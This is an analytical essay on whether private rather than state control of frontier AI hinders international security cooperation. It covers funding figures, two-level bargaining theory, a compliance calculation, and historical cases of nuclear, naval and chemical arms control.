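# State and private control of frontier AI, and what it means for security cooperation

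## Who controls frontier AI, and what would security cooperation over it mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side, and firms such as Moonshot in China. Governments buy these models, worry about them and increasingly regulate them, but no government has shown a comparable model of its own.

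Governments often developed older dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) before companies took them up. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of nuclear energy. European academics had the initial ideas, the US government launched the Manhattan Project to turn them into a bomb, and companies came in a decade later, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to private power plants. With AI, companies are leading development while people are still learning what the technology can do and how it can go wrong.

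Who controls frontier AI matters for diplomacy because states, not companies, sign treaties. A government that promises a rival it will limit some kind of AI is making a promise about firms it may not own, fund or fully understand.

### What a developer needs, and who supplies it

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. A developer (an organisation that trains such models) produces the weights by running a training program on many thousands of specialised chips. This also takes data centres to house the chips, electricity, skilled staff and a great deal of capital. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model.

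Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. Google also designs its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the largest data centres and rent out capacity in them. Google DeepMind is therefore part of a company that owns data centres, while Anthropic rents capacity on a huge scale. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed up for $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because that figure includes more than leases.

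Electricity comes from utilities and private generators, often under contracts that run for years. Governments influence this supply because they approve the sites, and CNAS describes state and local governments fighting new data centres. Staff mostly work for the companies directly, but some of their expertise also reaches the state. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that the US Army has taken senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir into a new unit, Detachment 201. Capital comes from investors, customers and, for the largest firms, older businesses such as advertising and cloud services. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it.

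### Five powers that make up control

"Who controls AI?" has no single answer because control consists of several powers that different people can hold. The table distinguishes five and applies them to the Manhattan Project and to Anthropic, a convenient example because it recently had to disclose so much about itself.

| Power | Manhattan Project | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership:** who holds the assets and appoints the managers | The US government, with contractors running many sites | Private shareholders, with special voting power for the founders |
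| **Funding:** who pays, and can stop paying | Congress | Investors and customers |
| **Direction of research:** who decides what to build next | The Army and the scientists it appointed | The company's leaders, under pressure from rivals |
| **Access:** who decides who gets the technology | The government, through secrecy rules | The company, within the law |
| **Veto over use:** who can forbid a particular use | The president | The company, through its terms of use; the government, where it has legal authority |

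Private firms and universities did much of the work on the atomic bomb, but the state held all five powers. Control of Anthropic is more complicated. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, identifies it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A stock market listing will spread ownership of the company but do much less to spread the power to direct its research. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can largely run the company indefinitely through a special "Class F" share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as a check on its management.

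Even the founders cannot set the company's direction freely. On the same reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It also makes clear that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its direction therefore depends partly on competitive pressure, which cannot be a party to negotiations.

Ownership is a poor guide to other forms of control. By July 2026, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government five per cent of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A stake of that size would give the government a share of the gains, but by itself no say over which models OpenAI releases. A government that owns no stake can still block a sale abroad through an export control, a legal requirement to obtain permission before supplying goods, software or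 technology to foreigners.

The powers that matter most directly for security are deciding who can use a model and vetoing particular uses, and companies have been exercising both. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold its Mythos model from the public after the model discovered a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws. CNAS uses the case to show that the risks are no longer hypothetical. The Belfer Center recounts that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first barred military use of their models and later dropped the restriction.

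The state control that matters for an international agreement is a government's ability to decide what developers build, who gets access to it and how they use it. A state could have these powers, which correspond to the last three rows of the table, without owning any shares in the developers.

### The money

Funding is where the gap between companies and governments is easiest to see, though the figures count different things.

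According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital expenditure in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total without SpaceX at $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

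Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Much of the AI hardware is used to serve customers rather than to train new models. However, the totals leave out researchers' salaries.

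The US government's research budget for AI is more than a hundred times smaller. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress, puts the president's request for fiscal 2026 at just over $2.8 billion. Its tables add up to about $4.2 billion for 2025 (an estimate) and $3.9 billion for 2024 (actual). These sums cover research and development at the participating agencies but exclude purchases of finished AI products. The tables also have no row for the intelligence agencies, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount. The 2026 request includes around $640 million for the Department of War and its research agency DARPA, less than the roughly $750 million for the National Institutes of Health. The budget does not look like an attempt to build a rival to GPT or Claude, and the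 council describes the research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led programme that applies AI to scientific research across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Scientific American, which also covered the pledge, reported that overall federal science funding is set to fall in 2027. The programme may overlap with the research budget, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

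Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts federal AI contracts in 2026 at $7.2 billion in obligated funds, the money that agencies have legally committed. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, about $90 billion of it from the Defense Department. Even that maximum, presumably spread over several years, is about a ninth of what the five companies plan to spend in one year.

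In principle, a government could perhaps outspend the companies, but the United States would need something close to a second defence budget just to match them. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares the $828 billion with the roughly $1 trillion that the country is spending on defence this fiscal year.

### What security cooperation covers

Security cooperation is joint action by states to reduce shared dangers. It runs from telephone lines to treaties with inspectors.

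Confidence-building measures are among the lightest forms of security cooperation. They lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. Two governments might set up a hotline for AI incidents, so that each could quickly tell the other that damage caused by an AI agent was not a deliberate attack. They might notify each other before a very large training run. They might also test models for the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and compare results.

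Arms control is among the most demanding forms of security cooperation. It consists of agreements between states to limit the development, possession or use of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* sorts these agreements by the stage at which they apply. Non-proliferation treaties try to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans, like the one on anti-personnel mines, forbid the weapon but not the technology behind it. Other treaties limit the number of weapons, and some restrict only how armies may use them in war. Verification, or checking whether the parties comply, varies just as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, whereas the parties to the first US–Soviet strategic arms agreements relied on their own intelligence services.

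Lamberth and Scharre find that whether an agreement is legally binding has had little effect on its success. They cite the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits missile exports, and tacit American and Soviet restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons.

The demands on private companies rise steeply along this range. A hotline needs only officials at each end who know what is going on. To notify a rival of training runs, a government must learn a company's plans in advance and share some of them. A verified limit on training might require foreign inspectors, or their instruments, inside a commercial data centre that holds trade secrets. If private control does hinder cooperation, it should hinder the more demanding measures far more than the less demanding ones.

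### Why states cooperate with rivals

States can cooperate in this way without being friendly. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) identifies several historical motives. States have wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did. They have also tried to restrain weapons that could make a crisis more dangerous or that cause suffering out of proportion to their military use.

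Such bargains last mostly because each side expects its rival to answer a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of law-of-war violations in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," since a breach by one side almost always led to breaches by the other.

States usually fail to achieve arms control. They keep weapons that work, which is why they have largely given up poison gas but not nuclear weapons, although nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Monitoring also involves an awkward trade-off, because the openness that reassures a rival may show it where to strike.

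A state also has to be able to keep its word. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, without any decision by the German government to end the restraint. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. If a government's imperfect control over its own pilots can ruin an understanding, its imperfect control over a private company's engineers might too.

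### Is private control really the obstacle?

Some features of AI would make it hard to negotiate over no matter who owned it. Lamberth and Scharre give three main reasons why AI is hard to control. It is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a submarine. It is still emerging, so states cannot tell which limits will make sense in ten years. Compliance is also hard to verify. They mention that civilian engineers do most of the development, but they do not list private ownership itself among the three reasons.

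The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that AI's military and civilian uses are deeply intertwined and often look identical from outside, so inspecting the military uses would expose a country's economic and military secrets. Putting every data centre under government control would not obviously change that. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Firms would have commercial reasons to join, such as better prices from government customers and continued access to lucrative markets.

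American companies built the missiles that the United States gave up under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, so private manufacture does not necessarily prevent an arms control agreement. But the government had paid for those missiles, specified them and taken delivery of them, which gave it every important power over them except ownership of the factory. Private control of those other powers could still be an obstacle to an agreement.

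The Belfer Center warns that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions and ethical standards of a few technology firms. CNAS argues that a single dominant provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's leverage, but that an industry split among many firms would make it harder to control access to powerful models or coordinate on safety.

The question is therefore how much harder, or conceivably easier, agreement becomes because companies hold powers that a government might otherwise hold. This is narrower than whether AI is hard to control, which almost everyone accepts, and it excludes the difficulties that would remain if the government held all five powers.

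## How does private development change a government's incentives to cooperate?

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, asked what the nuclear age could teach governments about AI. They listed three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies are driving the development of AI, while governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so a rival can't count it the way it can count physical weapons. AI is also advancing too fast for negotiations that take decades.

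They put private leadership first and worried about it because companies competing with one another weigh risks and rewards for themselves, so "national interests are certain to be underweighted". Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat the comparison but claim only that companies may undervalue those interests. The weaker claim seems safer, since a company that ignores its government can lose contracts and licences.

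Either way, this is a claim about what companies want, while treaties depend on what governments want and can deliver. Kissinger and Allison did not think private leadership ruled out a deal, and they urged Presidents Biden and Xi to start talking within weeks. But they also thought each country had to work out its position at home first, and private control creates most of its difficulties at that stage.

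### What makes agreement harder

A government can order its own laboratory to stop work, but to stop a company it needs legal authority, a rule that survives in court and some way of catching violations. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) shows this difference in the wording of the 2024 Global Digital Compact. UN members committed themselves to bringing their digital legislation into line with human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Governments' limited control over companies is partly their own choice. When the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

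*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls the resulting risk involuntary defection, in which a government means to keep its word but cannot. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so. In the mid-1980s, the Germans held back from economic coordination with the United States because they doubted that the Reagan administration could cut its budget deficit, however sincere the president was. Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds of defection apart. A government that always intended to cheat may therefore pretend that it could not comply, and private developers would give it a convenient excuse.

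Before agreeing to limit training, governments also need to know what they would give up and how soon a cheaper method would make the limit useless. The people who can best judge this mostly work for the companies the limit would restrict. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has a budget of $10 million, less than a top lab pays one senior researcher. Officials can ask the companies, but the companies have an interest in the answer. The companies' experience may also mislead officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against assuming that states could only use the methods that companies now use to save money. A state prepared to spend billions on cheating might train models in ways that no company has found worth trying.

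Limits on AI cost companies revenue, so companies lobby against them. Putnam's theory of the "two-level game" explains how such domestic pressure affects international negotiations. Negotiators from two governments bargain with each other (Level I), and each has to get the result accepted at home (Level II). Putnam calls this second step ratification, and he uses the term for much more than a vote in parliament. For example, if a government agrees to austerity with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Developers could similarly make an AI agreement fail by withholding information or engineering work that compliance requires.

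A government's "win-set" is the set of deals it could get accepted at home, and two governments can agree only on a deal that falls in both win-sets. Suppose that two states are negotiating a cap on the size of training runs (the numbers are invented). Companies in the leading state will tolerate any cap of 60 units or more, and the lagging state will accept anything up to 80, so the negotiators can settle anywhere from 60 to 80. If lobbying raises the companies' minimum to 70, only caps from 70 to 80 remain possible, which favors the leading state. If lobbying raises the minimum to 90, no deal is possible. Industry opposition can therefore strengthen a government's bargaining position, but too much of it prevents an agreement.

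Putnam expects groups with concentrated stakes to have special influence over ratification. Everyone would benefit from avoiding an AI disaster, but the costs of a cap would fall on a handful of firms. Shipbuilders used such influence to lobby against naval limits between the wars, while the chemical industry eventually supported the ban on chemical weapons. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules. He also writes that the White House postponed an executive order on voluntary model reviews in May 2026, reportedly because its own former AI "czar" objected, and issued a weaker version in June. How much the industry influenced these decisions is unclear, since President Trump's stated reason was to protect the American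 lead over China. A binding treaty would presumably meet more resistance than these voluntary reviews did.

An agreement between states can also leave domestic firms racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs, with no rival state involved. The labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months.

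In Gan's model, labs hurry mainly because they are competing for a prize. With no prize at stake, a lab would accept one more month of delay if it cut cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.0075. Racing labs would require a cut of 0.083, about eleven times as much. These figures describe a scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at an assumed pace, but the implication for diplomacy does not depend on the exact numbers. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command, for instance, each lab would have the same reason to hurry as before, and only an agreement that limits the labs' own pace would change that.

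Finally, private development means that trade secrets, as well as state secrets, limit what governments can share. Kissinger and Allison recall that during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow told each other how they kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists and rogue insiders, because each could suffer from the other's carelessness. A similar exchange about protecting model weights would make sense now, but those practices belong to companies. A government can declassify its own secrets, but it needs a company's consent or a law compelling disclosure to share the company's. The company would reasonably fear exposing its practices to commercial rivals as well as foreign spies. Inspections inside its data centres would raise the same problem more acutely.

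### What makes agreement easier

Limits do not always hurt companies, because they also bind competitors. In Gan's model, the labs are jointly better off under a common rule, but no lab can achieve this by slowing down alone. Its rivals would slow down by less than it does, and it would give up some of its chance at the prize. This fits developers' public statements, including Anthropic's position that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

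Labs might try to agree among themselves to slow down, but US competition law makes this difficult. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that a pause one lab adopts on its own is unlikely to count as a conspiracy, but that a contract in which several labs promise to pause if a model fails safety tests may raise antitrust concerns. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, and a treaty could extend the limit to foreign competitors, which no domestic law can easily do. A developer that wants to slow down safely therefore has a selfish reason to want a treaty.

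Such support may fade once rules are spelled out in detail. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. A ceiling set just above the leader's current model would also favor the leader over firms trying to catch up.

Yet disagreement within the industry can help a government reach an international agreement. To adapt an example of Putnam's, suppose that 45 per cent of those with influence want a cap on training runs but would rather have no agreement than a licensing scheme. Another 45 per cent want licensing but would rather have no agreement than a cap. The remaining 10 per cent prefer licensing but would take either over nothing. Each proposal then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can offer a foreign government either one. If 90 per cent had united behind the cap and rejected licensing, the negotiator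 could offer only the cap. A government with a single state laboratory may be similarly constrained.

Putnam developed the theory partly from the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to try to grow faster and the United States agreed to lift controls on its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding and used the foreign pressure to overcome opponents at home. An American official who wanted binding rules for developers might use a Chinese demand for them in the same way.

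Cross-border business could encourage cooperation by making conflict more expensive. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) points out that components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and that AI depends on equipment from many countries. Companies with suppliers or customers abroad lose more when relations break down, so by Putnam's reasoning they should be more willing to support agreements, just as international bankers tend to be less isolationist than small-town barbers.

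This mechanism looks weak for frontier AI. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia want to sell to China, but the leading American developers have little business there to protect, and some of them lobby for more rivalry. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic asked for tighter controls on China's access to computing power, to "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Dependence can also tempt a state to seize what it depends on. Ferguson thinks Beijing might try to take control of the Taiwan Strait because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

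Commercial projects may also alarm a rival less than military ones. When a company sells access to its models, foreign governments can often use them to see what they can do. The Manhattan Project gave foreign governments no such access. With less secrecy, a rival should be less likely to fear the worst, and so need less reassurance before signing an agreement.

Anthropic's Mythos model complicates this argument. A private company built it and publicly announced its abilities, yet Ferguson argues that the news is unlikely to have reassured Xi Jinping. He estimates that for at least six months the United States would have a tool for finding weaknesses in almost any computer system and China would not. He compares this period to the American atomic monopoly of 1945–49. Ferguson is guessing at Xi's thinking, but his reasoning is plausible, because a rival cares about what a model can do to it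 and who can use the model. He also describes the US military using Anthropic's Claude alongside a targeting system in its war with Iran, which leaves a rival little reason to be reassured that a private company developed the model.

### An illustrative calculation

The number of developers might change the value of an agreement by changing the chance, q, that the other side complies. Suppose a state keeps an agreed limit. To use invented numbers, it gains 10 if the other side also keeps the limit and loses 8 if the other side does not. The expected value is then 10q − 8(1 − q), or 18q − 8, so the agreement is worth having when q is above 8/18, about 0.44.

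Suppose the other side complies only if all of its developers do, and each developer decides independently. With five equally reliable developers, q is the reliability of one developer raised to the fifth power.

| Who develops AI on the other side | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One state programme, 95% reliable | 0.95 | 9.1 |
| Five independent developers, each 95% reliable | 0.77 | 5.9 |
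| Five independent developers, each 85% reliable | 0.44 | About 0 |

Moving from one programme to five equally reliable companies reduces the agreement's value by about a third, and a modest fall in each company's reliability then eliminates the rest. Putnam predicts that a negotiator who doubts the other side's ability to deliver will ask for more in return, because the doubt lowers the value of the deal. In the example, a deal with five reliable companies would have to offer a further 3.2 to be as attractive as a deal with one state programme. A negotiator also has an incentive to exaggerate such doubts to extract a better offer.

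The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the developers act independently, but developers in one country answer to the same regulators and courts. If all five always complied or violated together, q would return to 0.95 and the value to 9.1. If they acted together half of the time and independently the other half, q would be 0.86 and the value 7.5. Rivalry lowers the value, because one company's violation gives the others a reason to follow. The later violations don't change q, since the first has already broken the limit, but they increase the damage. If the loss rose from 8 to 12, five developers at 95 per cent would be worth 5.0 instead of 5.9.

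The example also treats every violation as equally disastrous. If a violation by any one of the five developers instead does a fifth of the harm, the expected value is 9.1 at 95 per cent reliability, the same as for the state programme, and 7.3 at 85 per cent. The whole penalty for having many developers comes from assuming that one violator is enough to defeat the agreement. That assumption is reasonable for a ban on building a very dangerous capability, which only one company has to break, but much less reasonable for a limit on a country's total computing power, where a small firm's cheating would hardly matter.

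More companies may also mean more leaks and whistleblowers. Staff move between firms, competitors watch one another, and an employee who discovers a violation may be freer to talk than a government scientist with a security clearance. If early warning let the other side halve its loss from 8 to 4, an agreement covering five developers, each 85 per cent reliable, would be worth 2.2 instead of nothing. Fear of exposure might also make the developers more reliable. But each additional company also gives thieves another place to steal model weights, and such a theft spreads the capability that the agreement was meant to contain. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the agreement limits.

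The 95 per cent for the state programme may be the most doubtful number in the table, because it is based on the assumption that the government wants to comply. If the chance of that were 50 per cent, even a perfectly obedient state laboratory would give a q of 0.5 and a value of 1. If the chance were below 44 per cent, the agreement would be worthless whether the state or a private company developed the AI.

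### The case against any AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), the American sceptics Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would actually limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

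They claim China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and in Soviet violations during the Cold War. China is also behind, so a rule that slows everyone down helps it catch up.

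Dodge and Hochberg add that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a treaty cannot count and cap it like missiles. One model might draft legal documents, write phishing emails and design proteins in one day, and an inspector counting equipment would notice no difference. According to a disclosure in the article, Claude largely wrote the article's section containing this argument. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, which does not require China's consent, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

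If they are right, private ownership is a side issue. On their argument, an American firm that obeys the law and fears the courts makes the United States a more reliable treaty partner, which reverses part of the usual worry about companies. The danger comes from a state that can tell its developers to ignore the rules. They raise private control as a problem only once, remarking that proprietary models "make effective verification impossible", but they do not develop the point.

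They are much more confident in their prediction about cheating than their evidence allows. Past violations show that verification and retaliation matter, but states have also kept agreements with rivals they distrusted. Their alternative also has an enforcement problem, which they partly admit when they cite smuggled chips and Chinese access to American cloud services as proof that nobody polices the existing controls rigorously. The point about general-purpose technology is stronger, because it would hold even if every developer were a government laboratory.

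Ferguson agrees that China is behind but draws the opposite conclusion from Dodge and Hochberg, who think a treaty would throw away the American advantage. He thinks China needs arms limitation now because its weakness exposes it to American action, and that fear of such action could lead it to act first, perhaps over Taiwan. He therefore sees the American lead as a danger that a treaty could reduce. Whether the developers are private or state-owned does not settle this dispute.

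### Whose race is it?

Private development may also distort how governments see their own interests. The leading AI companies are competing for market share, which is close to a zero-sum game. The Bennett School of Public Policy essay calls it tempting but misleading to think of nations as competing in the same way. AI resembles electricity in that one country's progress can make others richer too. On this view, governments have more room to cooperate than talk of a race suggests, and companies have a motive to hide this. Leading the Future, for instance, argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

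The essay is more convincing about economic growth than about security. American patients may benefit if a Chinese company builds a better medical model, but if the company builds a better tool for breaking into computer networks, American networks are in danger, and no gain from trade makes up for that. Ferguson treats the races between companies and between superpowers as separate and equally real, and the US government has made "global AI dominance" a national strategy.

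So governments are probably mistaken about what counts as part of the race. A limit on dangerous cyber capabilities would affect a real security rivalry, and each government would have reason to be cautious even if its companies had no opinion. But if a limit mainly threatened a company's sales, officials who relied on that company's estimate of the harm to the country could easily reject a deal that was in the country's interest.

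## What happened with earlier weapons technologies in state and private hands?

The arguments about incentives point in both directions, so this section checks them against what governments and companies did with earlier technologies. The five cases range from a complete state monopoly to software that companies wanted to sell to anyone.

| Case | Who held the technology | What industry wanted | What governments agreed | Enforcement |
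|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | The US government alone until 1954, then power companies too; states kept the weapons | Technical data, then light inspections and equal treatment | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspectors check civilian material in states without the bomb |
| **Warships** | Navies owned the ships; private yards built many of them | More orders | Washington treaty, 1922; nothing at Geneva, 1927 | Governments reported new ships to one another |
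| **Chemical weapons** | States held the weapons; companies made the ingredients | No ban in 1925; from 1978, a ban that protected trade secrets | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Company declarations and international inspections |
| **Biological weapons** | States ran the weapons programmes; companies and laboratories had much of the know-how | No routine visits | A ban in 1972, but no inspection protocol in 2001 | No formal verification |
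| **Encryption** | Intelligence agencies, then software companies too | Freedom to export | Shared export controls, soon loosened | National export licences |

### Nuclear energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near-monopoly on atomic technology, under a new Atomic Energy Commission, and ruled out private commercial use. State control was not enough to produce an international agreement in the years that followed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority, and both countries built hydrogen bombs. The early Cold War would probably have ruined any such plan, regardless of whether the laboratories were in state or private hands.

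According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the US government opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 mainly for strategic reasons. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would lead in civilian reactors and win over countries that were short of energy. Companies had asked for access to secret technical data, but many hesitated once they could get it, because reactors were expensive, profits looked distant and an accident was possible. By August 1955, only five companies or consortia had announced plans to build nuclear plants, though this was still more than the Atomic Energy Commission had expected. Private firms could now own reactors, but the government still owned the fuel, licensed every plant and kept sole control of the weapons programme.

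The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, therefore had to deal with a commercial industry. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their civilian nuclear material, so West German and Japanese firms would have to admit inspectors while their American competitors would not. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) describes how governments complained that the treaty would discriminate against their nuclear industries. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance.

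The complaint mattered because several industrial states would not ratify the treaty until they had satisfactory inspection rules. A committee needed 82 sessions to write them, as West Germany's envoy Ungerer recalled in *Safeguards* (1971). Inspectors would normally visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant. The agency could ask for no more information than it needed, had to protect commercial secrets, and could not send an inspector the host state rejected.

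Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection, described the principle behind these rules. Inspectors treat each part of the fuel cycle as a closed block and follow the flow of material through it. If, hypothetically, 100 kilograms of uranium entered a plant and the operator could account for only 97, inspectors could ask about the difference without studying the manufacturing process.

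Johnson's offer had little practical effect. Hibbs explains that inspections cost money and checking a civilian plant in a country that already has the bomb usually achieves little. In the 1990s, the IAEA calculated that inspecting all civilian nuclear activity in the recognised nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. Ungerer thought that the inspection rules had removed most of the industrial states' fears and that inspections in the United States and Britain could remove the rest. Few of those inspections took place, but West Germany and Japan ratified the treaty anyway.

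### Warships

Private yards built many of the ships that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited. Private ownership hardly hindered enforcement, because the yards' main customers were navies. When the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship tonnage, each government ordered fewer battleships. The treaty also barred their yards from building warships above its size limits for countries that had not signed it, and it required the five governments to tell one another about replacement ships. It provided no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

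Every limit on warships meant lost orders for the shipyards. The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and in 1927 the American, British and Japanese governments met in Geneva to try to agree on a limit. Bethlehem Steel and other American shipbuilders hired William Shearer, a campaigner for a bigger navy, to attend for $25,000. The arrangement became a scandal in 1929, when Shearer sued three shipbuilders for $257,655 in back pay and, according to Time's *Arson*, said he had spent large sums to "break up" the conference.

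In *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction*, President Hoover (1929) called it "obviously against public interest" for shipbuilders to secretly fund campaigns against arms limits. Bethlehem's president replied that a manager had hired Shearer only as an observer, and that the company dropped him when it learned he was a propagandist. The same manager had helped hire Shearer once before, to promote merchant shipping.

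Shearer probably did not change the outcome of the conference. He had reason to exaggerate his influence while suing for payment, and according to the news report *Naval Propagandist* (1929), he told a Senate committee that he did not claim to have broken up the conference. He may still have done some harm. In a letter quoted in *Against Britain* (1929), Britain's former navy minister accused him of misrepresenting British aims to stir up ill feeling. But the governments also had a real disagreement, since Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones.

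Some American officers apparently shared the shipbuilders' aims. Shearer said in *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929) that navy officers had supplied his data and that four admirals had asked him in 1924 to campaign against naval reductions. Nationalising the yards would not have removed the officers' opposition. The three governments agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, although private yards were still building many of the ships.

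### Chemical weapons

The US chemical industry first opposed and later supported international bans on chemical weapons. Part of the industry made poison gas in the First World War and then helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. By 1978, its leading trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was supporting negotiations for a much stronger ban.

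The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, gives three reasons for the change. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no military sales. They expected to get a better treaty by helping to write it. They had also learned from public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam how badly military work could damage their reputation.

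Negotiators needed the companies' help because ordinary factories handle the ingredients of chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard agent in a single step. The United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants. The treaty sorts chemicals into "schedules" by danger and commercial use. Companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it, and larger plants must admit inspectors from a new international organisation.

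Industry obtained limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Plants handling Schedule 3 chemicals, which have wide commercial uses, get 120 hours' notice of a routine visit, which can last up to 24 hours. For the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, plants get 48 hours' notice and the visit can last up to 96 hours. Companies may cover sensitive equipment, and the treaty has a separate annex on confidential information. The manufacturers' association said "We helped write the provisions" in a statement quoted in *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a briefing from the American ratification debate.

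In June 1991, the American industry association and its foreign counterparts proposed extending inspections to every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. Negotiators had planned to inspect plants mostly in Western countries, so wider inspections would share the burden with competitors elsewhere. The US government at first favoured the idea, then helped to narrow it because it wanted to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that protecting national security secrets caused much more trouble in the negotiations than protecting commercial ones.

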